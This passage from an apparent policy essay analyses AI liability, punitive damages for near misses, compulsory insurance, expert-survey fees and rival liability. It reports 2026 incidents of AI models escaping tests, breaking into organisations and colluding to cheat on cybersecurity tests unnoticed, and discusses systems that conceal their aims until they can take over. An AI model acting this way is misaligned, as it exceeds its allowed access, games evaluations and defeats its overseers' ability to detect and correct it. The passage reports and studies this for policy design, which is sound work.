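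*N* also depends on which disasters count as impossible to compensate. Weil's paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, enough for about a thousand deaths at $10 million each. He would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm, so it would count towards *N* under a $10 billion threshold but not under a $1 trillion one.

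Awards of this size would also give some plaintiffs an enormous windfall. Weil has suggested paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. This would not weaken the developer's incentive, since it pays the same amount whoever receives the money. But victims and their lawyers would need a large enough share to make a difficult lawsuit worthwhile.

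### Why a sceptic might respond

Under ordinary liability, the damages a developer expects to pay for a catastrophe depend on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Weil's rule ties them instead to how likely the developer thinks a near miss is and how it expects a jury to assess the catastrophe. A developer that dismisses the risk of an AI takeover may still expect its agents to deceive a few customers, so the rule could still give it a reason to take precautions.

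For the risk with an *N* of $1 billion, suppose that a $40 million precaution would halve the chance of catastrophe without changing the 50% chance of a near miss. Under ordinary liability, even a developer who accepted the estimates would not pay for the precaution. The developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its $50 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $2.5 million on average. Under Weil's rule, the precaution cuts the award after a near miss from $2 billion to $1 billion, which saves the developer $500 million on average.

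A developer would take the precaution if its belief factor for near misses were above 0.08. With a factor of 0.1, meaning it thinks a near miss ten times less likely than the best estimate, it would expect to save $50 million, which is enough to justify the precaution. With a factor of 0.01, it would expect to save only $5 million, which is not enough. The developer's belief factor for the catastrophe itself does not affect the calculation, so it could be zero.

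The calculation assumes that the developer expects the jury to accept an *N* of $1 billion. A developer who considers AI takeover science fiction might expect his experts to convince the jury of that. If he accepts the 50% chance of a near miss but thinks the jury is only 20% likely to accept the estimate and will otherwise award no punitive damages, his expected saving falls to $100 million, which is still enough. He also has to believe that the jury would recognise what the precaution had achieved. If he expects every jury to assume the worst, he has little reason to make his system safer except in ways that prevent the incident.

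The threat of punitive damages after near misses should most influence developers who expect to find faults early and fix them, because they expect a series of small failures and could face punitive damages for each one. It should have the least influence on developers who think accidents happen only to careless rivals. These developers may accept that near misses are common in the industry and still think their own chance of having one is close to zero.

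### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 the industry had several incidents that might count as near misses. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. Anthropic's models did this on their own, according to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), some OpenAI models had begun colluding in the spring to cheat on tests of their cybersecurity skills, and staff did not notice for weeks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands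 of security incidents.

These incidents make it harder for a developer to claim that near misses won't happen. Even LeCun, who thinks they are preventable, accepts that they occur, and a developer who agrees with him should expect to pay for any it fails to prevent. It is less clear whether a court could use these incidents to charge a developer for a catastrophe that did not happen.

A jury would first have to decide whether the intrusion caused a loss that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it. The owner has to spend heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself, but could not recover that money under present tort law. Weil's formula gives no punitive damages if *CP* is zero. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to recognise a new duty of care for such cases. Without one, a developer might pay nothing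 for the most informative near misses, because its model did no damage.

The jury would also need to know what the model had been asked to do. If a developer tells a model to break into a practice target and it attacks a real company by mistake, the incident shows poor containment but may be little evidence of the model's aims. If the model knew that the target was off limits and attacked it anyway, the evidence of misalignment is much stronger. The collusion seems closer to the second case, since people who set tests don't want the models to cheat.

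Poor containment could still justify punitive damages under Weil's formula, which depends on how much precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. A better sandbox might help prevent both, but experts would have to tell the jury whether it would also have held a more capable model that was deliberately trying to escape.

It also matters why the damage stopped where it did. If an alarm worked as intended, the developer can argue that the incident was never close to a catastrophe. Luck played a larger part if nothing prompted the model to go further. When staff take weeks to notice misbehaviour, the delay is evidence that monitoring did not stop it. The jury would then have to consider what the model could have done with more time, which requires test results from before the incident.

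A developer could argue that thousands of security incidents without a catastrophe show that the risk is tiny, while a claimant could reply that each one was another chance for something to go badly wrong. The method would become more practical if many of these incidents did compensable harm. If a system had an *N* of $1 billion and was expected to cause 20,000 similar incidents, its developer would owe only $50,000 in punitive damages for each, which a court could easily collect. But an investigation into a security incident does not establish that a model misbehaved or that anyone suffered a loss, so the total is a poor guide to how many incidents would count.

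### Catastrophes without a warning

The most serious objection to Weil's proposal is that the worst systems may not cause near misses, because they might behave well until they are able to take over. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), likewise doubts that courts will find enough small harms correlated with the large ones.

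Weil gave Filan several reasons to expect some warnings. A system may care only about one task and not mind if people catch it afterwards. It may attempt a takeover before it is capable of one, perhaps by scamming people to build up resources. It could act early because it expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals. And even if one system causes no near misses, a slightly different one might, so a developer can't safely assume its own will cause none.

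He also points out that deterrence requires only that developers expect near misses. If lawmakers adopted the rule in advance and every developer took enough care, courts might never have to apply it. This reasoning holds for a developer who shares the official view of the risk, but a sceptic may need to see a rival pay damages first. Filan suggested that ten cases would be better than one because they would make awards more predictable.

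The 2026 incidents partly support Weil, since they show that current models do misbehave in ways people notice. They can't show how often a more capable system would reveal its aims. A drafter worried mainly about systems that conceal their aims should not rely on punitive damages.

### Preventing only the small incidents

A developer could also respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train its system never to deceive patients in clinical trials without fixing the underlying misalignment. Economists and AI researchers call this a Goodhart problem, after Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

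Weil designed his formula to avoid this. If the developer reduces compensable harm but not catastrophic risk, *CT* falls and *N* stays the same, so each remaining victim receives a larger award. In the table, if *N* is $1 billion, cutting the chance of a near miss from 50% to 10% leaves the expected payment at $1 billion. Weil acknowledges that the formula does not work if a developer eliminates all compensable harm, because nobody could then sue it.

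Limited assets create a much larger exception. If *N* is $81 billion, the same reduction cuts the expected payment from $25 billion to $5 billion without making the world any safer from catastrophe. The developer can't pay the full award in either case, so it gains by going bankrupt less often. It also saves nothing by reducing *N* unless the award falls below its assets. The formula therefore gives the wrong incentive when the catastrophic risk is greatest.

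A developer might also hide near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions themselves, but they might have been slower to do so if each disclosure could lead to an award of billions of dollars. The prospect of punitive damages also adds to the reluctance to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes. He suggests that lawmakers consider extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit over an incident that it failed to discover and disclose, or failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose. Without a provision like this, a near-miss rule would give developers a strong reason to keep incidents secret.

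### Juries and the value of a noisy signal

Weil replied to Filan that juries don't have to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, which they are unlikely to do when experts' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing from opposing experts. If their estimates of *N* are right on average, developers will still expect to pay the right amount, even if individual estimates are too high or too low.

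Jury awards that vary but are correct on average can give developers the right incentive only if the awards can be collected in full. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $25 billion or $75 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can pay only $50 billion of the larger award, so it pays $37.5 billion on average. The awards must also rise with the risk the developer took. If juries chose figures at random, a developer could not reduce its expected award by being careful.

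In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) argued that existing punitive damages are close to random. He compared Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, which did not allow them, with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, while the others had about 13.5. He found no significant evidence that punitive damages made companies safer, even after adjusting for differences in income and industry, and recommended abolishing them for corporate safety and environmental cases.

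The comparison is weaker evidence against Weil's proposal than it looks. It covers only four states without punitive damages, and a company with plants across the country may follow one safety policy everywhere. The oil company Exxon also helped fund the research. Viscusi was studying juries with almost no guidance, whereas Weil would give juries a formula and expert estimates. Still, Viscusi observed that no state had adopted the refined economic criteria that scholars recommend. Legislatures that reformed punitive damages chose simple caps.

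Trout expects estimates of the correlation between small and large harms to be improvised, vary widely and ignore much of the available information. Weil agrees that the estimates need more technical work, but says that regulators would face a harder task, since they would have to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. This is a good argument against detailed safety rules, but it is less effective against Trout's alternative, a fee based on expert surveys, which like liability would leave developers to find the right precautions.

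Trout also thinks the signal to developers would be too indirect, so they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. This is plausible because the $40 million precaution saves the developer $500 million by halving the award, and a legal team that halved the chance of losing would save it just as much. A developer who thinks the safeguards are useless would probably hire the lawyers, though one who believes in the risk has other reasons to choose safety.

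### Recklessness and sincere disbelief

Trout also objects that the proposal is unprecedented, may violate the Constitution and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Weil largely accepts this. He told Filan that changing punitive damages was the hardest part of his plan and that courts were unlikely to do it. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier either, although Polinsky and Shavell are much better known than Weil.

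The first barrier is state law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's test, which requires an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others", and a leading treatise describes the modern standard as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A developer that sincerely thinks misalignment is impossible may not be consciously disregarding any risk. Punitive damages would therefore be easier to win against Menlove, who said he would "chance it" with his haystack, than against an executive with "zero concerns".

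This would reverse the incentive that Weil wants. If an executive signed a statement about extinction risk and then released a dangerous system, his signature could be used as evidence against him, while an executive who had dismissed the same risk on television could cite that dismissal in his defence.

Sincere disbelief is a limited defence. Courts can infer from a company's test results and staff memos that it knew of a risk, whatever its chief executive told reporters. The defence can also fail if the company knew facts that made the danger obvious, and since the intrusions of 2026, every major developer has known that agents can get out of test environments. An executive may doubt that agents could take over the world, but he would find it hard to deny knowing that they could break into another company's computers. The defence is therefore strongest against the part of the award that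 depends on catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan adds that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it could not reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour. He found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over misaligned behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent. The developers that were sued have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk but wants to make the same claim needs to have taken some precautions it can show the jury.

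Lawmakers could remove the problem by allowing punitive damages for AI near misses without proof of recklessness. Weil argues that a rule meant to deter should not require recklessness, because ordinary damages can be too low whether or not the defendant was reckless. Many judges and scholars, however, see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and would object to punishing a company that had done nothing blameworthy. Weil thinks this may be why courts ignored Polinsky and Shavell.

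A drafter could accommodate both views by tying the extra damages to conduct that doesn't depend on what the developer believes. Besides failure to disclose, Ramakrishnan suggests penalising failure to hire independent experts to investigate the relevant risks. After a catastrophic harm, he would also penalise a developer that omitted a concrete precaution used by a comparable rival, if the omission plausibly caused the harm. A sceptical developer can comply with such rules without changing its view, and a court can check whether it complied. But Ramakrishnan doubts that changes like these could fully offset the incentive that liability gives developers not to investigate.

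A legislature would have to change another rule. In almost every state, damages for a wrongful death cover the losses of surviving relatives and expenses before death, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil notes that if everyone died quickly and painlessly, the damages would logically be zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far. But the $10 million figure comes from regulatory agencies, and a statute should allow juries to use it.

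Legislatures rarely make it easier to sue, and Weil admits that most tort reform statutes make it harder. He thinks his proposal would have its best chance in a political crisis, when lawmakers might be considering a ban on some AI development and liability would look moderate by comparison.

### Constitutional limits

Even a statute has to satisfy the Due Process Clause, which the Supreme Court has used to limit punitive damages since the 1990s. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. The jury set his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found this grossly excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. It also held that defendants need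 fair notice of how severely a state may punish them.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had mishandled a claim and caused $1 million of harm. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that the limit might be lower when compensation is substantial. Utah's courts had defended the award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which is Polinsky and Shavell's argument. The Supreme Court replied that the low chance of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

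Limiting punitive damages to nine times compensatory damages would make Weil's formula almost irrelevant. Each of the 300 patients could receive at most $1.8 million in punitive damages, instead of the $540 million the formula requires. The total for all patients would fall from $162 billion to $540 million, a third of 1% of the original amount.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even more direct obstacle, because it bars juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of *N* is possible harm to such people. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may still consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.

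Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). TXO, an oil company, made a bad-faith claim to Alliance's drilling rights to avoid paying royalties. Alliance spent $19,000 defeating the claim, and a jury awarded it $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award, although it was 526 times what Alliance had spent. The main opinion compared the $10 million with the millions Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. It quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars.

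The man with the gun is a good analogy for a near miss, but *TXO* helps Weil less than it appears to. TXO acted deliberately, and its scheme threatened the same company that sued. In *Philip Morris*, the Court said that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. A patient in the clinical trial can say that extinction would have killed her too. But if the court multiplies the $10 million value of her life by the one-in-a-million risk, her potential loss is $10. If it ignores the probability and counts her life in full, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $90 million. No case settles which approach a court should take when the disaster was so unlikely.

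A clear statute would make punitive damages for near misses more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Weil thinks it might satisfy much of the Court's concern about notice, because developers would know the rule before they trained or released a system. It would not by itself resolve the objection in *Philip Morris* to punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Lawmakers might avoid that objection by having the state collect a civil penalty for endangering the public, since the state can act for everyone at risk. The penalty would still have to satisfy the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, and a developer who dismisses the risk of catastrophe would argue that any fine for it is excessive.

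## Using insurers, rivals and the state to replace the developer's risk estimate

A developer pays damages, fines and punitive awards only after something has gone wrong, so it has to guess what it will owe when deciding how to act beforehand. An insurance premium is due in advance, and the insurer sets it using its own estimate of the risk.

In 2024, Weil conceded to Filan that liability alone would not worry LeCun much, and proposed compulsory insurance as well. A developer would then have to convince an insurer that its system was safe. Weil expects insurers to be much more cautious than developers, because they lose money on any policy that pays out more than it earns. He said bringing them in would "put a brake on the process".

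### How a premium changes a sceptic's decision

In the earlier example, a $5 billion accident has a 2% chance of happening, or 0.5% if the developer spends $20 million on monitoring. Suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $5 billion, and the insurer accepts the best estimate of the risk. A fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout, is $100 million without the monitoring and $25 million with it. The monitoring therefore costs $20 million and saves $75 million in premiums. The developer's own view of misalignment doesn't affect this calculation, so even a developer with a *b* of zero, whom no award of damages could influence, buys the monitoring.

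Careful believers also pay less than they would under multiplied damages. Awards large enough to sway a sceptic with a *b* of 0.01 left a careful believer expecting to pay $667 million. Here a careful believer pays $25 million, and nobody has to find out what either developer believes.

The insurance has to be compulsory. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 expects a $5 billion policy to pay out $1 million on average, so it would not choose to buy one for $25 million. Trout points out that overconfident people generally buy less insurance than they should.

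All of this assumes that the premium falls when the developer takes precautions. If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both $100 million, the sceptic pays and changes nothing. Believers may get worse. Under plain strict liability the monitoring would have saved a believer $75 million in expected damages, but now the insurer pays those damages and the monitoring saves the believer nothing. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. (Menlove may have been an early case.)

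A flat premium can still affect whether a developer releases a system. If a release is worth $60 million to the developer, a $100 million premium will deter it. With a premium that rewards precautions, the developer would pay $45 million for monitoring and insurance together and go ahead. The flat premium therefore blocks a product that would have been worth releasing with monitoring.

Insurers usually limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, as when a motorist pays the first few hundred dollars of a repair. This gives a sceptic almost no extra incentive to take care. If the developer had to pay the first $500 million of a loss, the monitoring would reduce its expected payment by $7.5 million on the best estimate, but by only $75,000 on its own estimate at a *b* of 0.01. The insurer therefore has to rely on its prices and conditions to influence sceptics.

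The size of the policy matters as well. The table shows what a complete sceptic would do under different policies.

| Insurance the law requires | Premium without monitoring | Premium with monitoring | Does a complete sceptic buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, priced on the best estimate | $100 million | $25 million | Yes |
| $5 billion, at one price for everybody | $100 million | $100 million | No |
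| $5 billion, from an insurer that thinks the risk a fifth as large | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| $2 billion, priced on the best estimate | $40 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $500 million, priced on the best estimate | $10 million | $2.5 million | No |

The policy has to cover at least $1.33 billion before the developer saves more on the premium than it spends on monitoring. Weil would let a regulator set the amount by estimating the worst harm a system could do. The developer could release the system if it found an insurer willing to cover that much at an affordable price. If the regulator shared the developer's scepticism, it might require only $500 million of cover, and the developer would then not buy the monitoring, even if the insurer did its job well.

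It also matters when the insurance starts to pay. According to Trout, Weil would prefer it to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, because the developer would still have a great deal to lose. This works for a developer who believes in the risk. But a sceptic with $50 billion would have to pay for the whole $5 billion accident itself, so it would again rely on its own risk estimate. Under Weil's preferred design, his answer to Filan would therefore fail for every accident that the company could afford.

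A better arrangement for a mixed industry is a policy that covers damages from near the first dollar up to a limit, with the developer liable for the rest. With $2 billion of cover, the monitoring saves a complete sceptic $30 million in premiums. It saves a believer the same $30 million, plus $45 million in expected damages on the $3 billion above the limit, so both buy the monitoring.

### What insurers would have to get right

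In 2025, Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI systems, described the conditions under which insurers reduce harm instead of merely paying for it. He thinks the AI industry badly needs outside judgment, because venture investors reward founders for taking large risks and because the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction. If he is right, competition will tend to put developers with a low *b* in the lead.

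Insurers, however, must be able to assess the risk. They have done fairly well with catastrophic dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, and worse with ones they had not considered. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers as a whole paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims that year. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, got through COVID-19 in reasonable shape. Business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Misalignment is now a known danger, if only because people have argued about it so publicly.

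These results concern whole markets. An insurer can charge an industry the right amount in total without knowing which customers are careful, but the monitoring example depends on the insurer knowing that. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to base premiums on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the sectors that use its products. Trout replies that even crude premiums make developers bear some of the cost of releasing more systems. That is a reasonable answer for sceptical developers, since ordinary liability influences the decision to release less than any other, but crude premiums don't get them to install the monitoring.

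An insurer can get developers to install monitoring by making it a condition of the policy, much as cyber insurers require customers to use a second login step. The insurer then needs to know only that monitoring is worth having, and a developer who doubts the risk but must have insurance has to comply. Somebody still has to check that the monitoring works, and developers employ most of the people who can do that. An insurer would also depend on the same tests as everybody else to detect a system that conceals its aims.

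Developers must also be unable to insure themselves. Large companies often own a captive, an insurance company whose only customer is its parent. Trout expects the biggest AI companies to use theirs if the law allows it. The company would then pay the premium to its own subsidiary, at a price that reflected the company's own beliefs. A captive run by people with a *b* of 0.01 would consider $1 million a fair price for the $5 billion policy. Letting a developer hold cash in reserve instead of buying insurance has the same flaw, because a sceptic doesn't expect to lose the cash.

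Competition between insurers creates a subtler problem, because a sceptical developer that simply chooses the lowest price will end up with a sceptical insurer. Suppose three insurers put the chance of the accident at 2%, 1% and 0.4%, and quote $100 million, $50 million and $20 million. The developer takes the $20 million policy. Monitoring would cut that premium by $15 million, which is less than the monitoring costs.

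Weil assumes that losses discipline insurers who make this mistake, but when accidents are rare, those losses may be slow to arrive. If the 2% is a yearly risk, an insurer that ignores it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Underwriters can also win business now with low prices and leave the losses to their successors. There are some safeguards. Insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk. European regulators require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and Trout would accept only insurers rated highly for financial strength.

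An insurer profits by reducing its payouts, which it can do in ways other than preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer low safety standards, since courts judge each company partly by what the others do. Insurers gain less from such tactics under strict liability. This is an argument for pairing strict liability with compulsory insurance, even though negligence often works better on developers who dismiss the risk when there is no insurance.

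### The market in 2026

In late 2025, brokers still expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Few of those policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. The policies offered less protection against catastrophes. Trout considered it almost certain that they excluded warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limited the payment for any single claim.

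Since then insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI risks. In August they appeared to be preparing to exclude these risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November such exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most insurers remain silent on the subject. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market with no clear standard, in which silence could lead to disputed claims. The new exclusions may also cause disputes, a prediction made in the subtitle of Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*.

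Some insurers do sell cover for AI products, including start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and established companies such as Chubb and Munich Re. When Trout surveyed them in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Insurers told him that a few large companies might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of perhaps 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. He expected cover to be unavailable much above $500 million, well short of the $1.33 billion that the monitoring example requires.

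The quoted prices suggest that insurers are cautious, as Weil hoped. In the example, the fair price for a $300 million policy is 2% of the limit, or $6 million. At 6% to 10%, the policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. If monitoring cut that price by three-quarters, the developer would save $13.5 million to $22.5 million, which might barely cover the cost of the monitoring. But much of the price is a charge for not knowing the risk, and an insurer may not reduce that charge just because one developer has installed better monitoring.

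Anthropic, which takes misalignment risk seriously, warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had also not fully covered an ordinary legal loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

An exclusion shows a sceptical developer that insurers don't want to rely on his estimate of the risk, but it gives him no discount for reducing that risk. If lawmakers required $2 billion of cover now, many developers might find no insurer willing to sell it, and the requirement would in effect be a ban, even though legislators had not voted for one. A sceptic could fairly object that insurers were refusing because they lacked data, not because they had found his system dangerous.

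Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government action to build a stronger insurance market and sees insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption, while Weil wants insurance to slow it down. These aims are compatible if insurers speed up safe products and slow down dangerous ones. But a drafter should look closely at any subsidy meant to make cover cheap, because one that lowers premiums as much for careless developers as for careful ones gives the careless no added reason to change.

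### A narrow requirement and who should run it

Trout would require insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for named kinds of catastrophe. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from a highly rated insurer that is not its captive. He prefers this to making many companies buy small policies for every sort of AI harm. Insurers give large policies far more attention, whereas with small ones they can wait for claims and adjust their prices later.

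Since nobody now sells such policies, Trout would have the government push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers failed to form one, the government would make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, in which they share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout ranks the mutual first because it would have access to the developers' engineers and would return any surplus to its members, so they would gain from preventing accidents.

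The nuclear industry has a mutual that works this way. After the Three Mile Island accident, the owners of American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insures only the institute's members. Trout recounts that the institute once got a chief executive removed by sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator. But these owners had all just seen a reactor partly melt down, so they could not dismiss the risk as science fiction.

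If most of the developers in an AI mutual dismissed misalignment, they would elect its directors and could set premiums to match. The premiums would then look like an independent estimate of the risk but reflect the developers' own belief. For an industry of sceptics, an association of insurers would probably be better than a mutual, which reverses Trout's ranking. The insurers would know less about the technology and charge more, but they would lose money if the sceptics were wrong. A drafter who still wants a mutual could give outside experts control of its premiums.

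### When more insurance costs victims more

Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who is drafting the American Law Institute's work on AI liability, points to a cost of strict liability that most of its supporters overlook. Many injured people already have their own insurance, particularly health insurance. If a developer is strictly liable, its liability insurer pays for injuries that the victims' policies would have covered anyway. Developers pass the cost of this extra coverage on to their customers, so the public pays twice to insure against the same injuries.

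Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may reduce risk when negligence is too hard to prove, but he argues that the reduction has to be worth more than the extra insurance it builds into product prices. Suppose strict liability would prevent $40 million of injuries a year but add $60 million to the price of AI products, mostly to cover medical bills that health insurers were already paying. The people the rule is meant to protect would be $20 million a year worse off.

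The case against relying on strict liability alone is stronger when the developer dismisses misalignment risk. Such a developer takes few extra precautions, so the public would pay for a second layer of insurance and get little safety in return. Premiums that reward precautions would make the developer more careful, which would give the public more safety for its money.

The argument is also much stronger for frequent injuries to customers, who have health insurance and pay the higher prices, than for some other harms. Bystanders don't pay those prices. A company whose network was wrecked by an AI agent may have an insurance policy that now excludes AI. In a large enough catastrophe, the victims' insurers could fail too. Geistfeld's point is therefore a good reason to limit compulsory insurance to large harms, as Trout recommends for other reasons.

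### Strict liability with a limit and one insurer

Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, which he calls critical AI occurrences. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Including events that could have been catastrophic would cover some near misses, but the insurer would still pay only for the harm that occurred.

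He expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, as they do for nuclear plants. There would then be only one seller, so a sceptical developer could not buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. A single insurer also keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. The American nuclear pool employs engineers who inspect plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. Its inspections did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, which had liability insurance at the time.

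Under this scheme, the pool's risk estimate sets the price of insurance. Because victims can claim only from the developer, most others who might correct that estimate, such as a hospital or bank using the system, have little liability incentive to assess the danger themselves. An error by the pool's experts affects every developer's premium at once, making it too low if they are too sceptical of the risk and too high if they are too fearful. Developers who are overcharged cannot buy insurance elsewhere. Trout suggests that the government regulate the pool's prices, which would make premiums depend on the regulator's beliefs about the risk as well.

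### A fee set by surveying experts

No insurer can cover a disaster that would bankrupt the insurance industry or kill everyone. For these risks, Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer. It would promise to pay victims and would charge developers a compulsory fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. If everyone died, there would be no victims left to pay, so for extinction risk the fee would only be a tax.

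The fee avoids the main weaknesses of punitive damages for near misses, because it doesn't require waiting for a near miss or collecting an enormous award from a bankrupt company. In the earlier example, a system created $1 billion of expected harm that no court could compensate, and a $40 million precaution would halve it. If the fee equaled the expected harm, the precaution would reduce it from $1 billion to $500 million, so a developer would take the precaution whatever it believed about the risk.

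Estimating the risk is the difficult part. Under Trout's proposal, a government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems but also have the most reason to play down the danger. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

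Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a particular disaster. If the experts predict on average that 20% of the group will say yes, and 35% do, those who said yes earn a bonus.

Experts have a financial reason to answer honestly because people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than others do. An expert who thinks the risk is high expects more "yes" answers than the group predicts, so she expects to earn more by answering "yes" herself. This works only if she believes that most of the others are answering honestly too.

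A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the bonus, so Trout would either make the bonus very large or ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colluded, reward whistleblowers and forbid participants from privately polling the experts just before the survey.

These measures address lying but not sincere disbelief. A sceptic who answers honestly gives a very low number, and the method may pay him for it. The fee then depends on who is on the panel and how the government combines their answers. Suppose some of the experts accept the best estimate and the rest think the risk is a hundred times smaller. If the government uses the median, the precaution saves the developer only $5 million once sceptics are a majority, and the developer declines it. If the government uses the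 average, the precaution still saves about $55 million when nine in ten experts are sceptics, which is enough to justify it. But a few very high answers can inflate the average. If one expert in a hundred thinks the risk is a hundred times larger than the best estimate and the others accept that estimate, the fee roughly doubles.

The fee also has to be lower for developers who take more care. Trout criticises the old fees for government cover of nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely. He recommends tying his fee to the computing power used in training, which could have the same flaw unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards. Weil told Filan that he doubts anyone can yet judge a system's risk well enough before release to tax it properly. He would rather wait until the system has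 done some harm and revealed more about its risk. Waiting could be the more dangerous choice for systems that conceal their aims.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects to support and the government adds more money to projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, a project to which four developers gave $1 million each would receive $16 million in total, while a single developer's $4 million would attract no government money. Even a developer sceptical of misalignment risk might contribute if the research seemed likely to reduce its fee.

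### Making rivals pay

Friedman's proposal of shared residual liability would make a developer's competitors responsible for judging it. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman takes the idea from the state associations that use surviving insurers' money to protect the customers of failed ones.

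Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, and five rivals share the remaining $150 billion equally. An $80 million precaution would cut the chance of this disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the developer doesn't believe in the risk and won't pay for the precaution. On the best estimate, it would save each rival $30 million in expected losses, or $150 million in total. No rival would pay for it alone, but the five could fund it by contributing $16 million each, and all would come out ahead.

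Rivals might also find cheaper ways to influence a developer who dismisses misalignment risk. Friedman suggests that developers could agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools, or form a mutual insurer that gives more cover to members who take more precautions. He would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary. That exemption would need careful limits, because a rival who can demand an audit can use it to delay a competitor's product.

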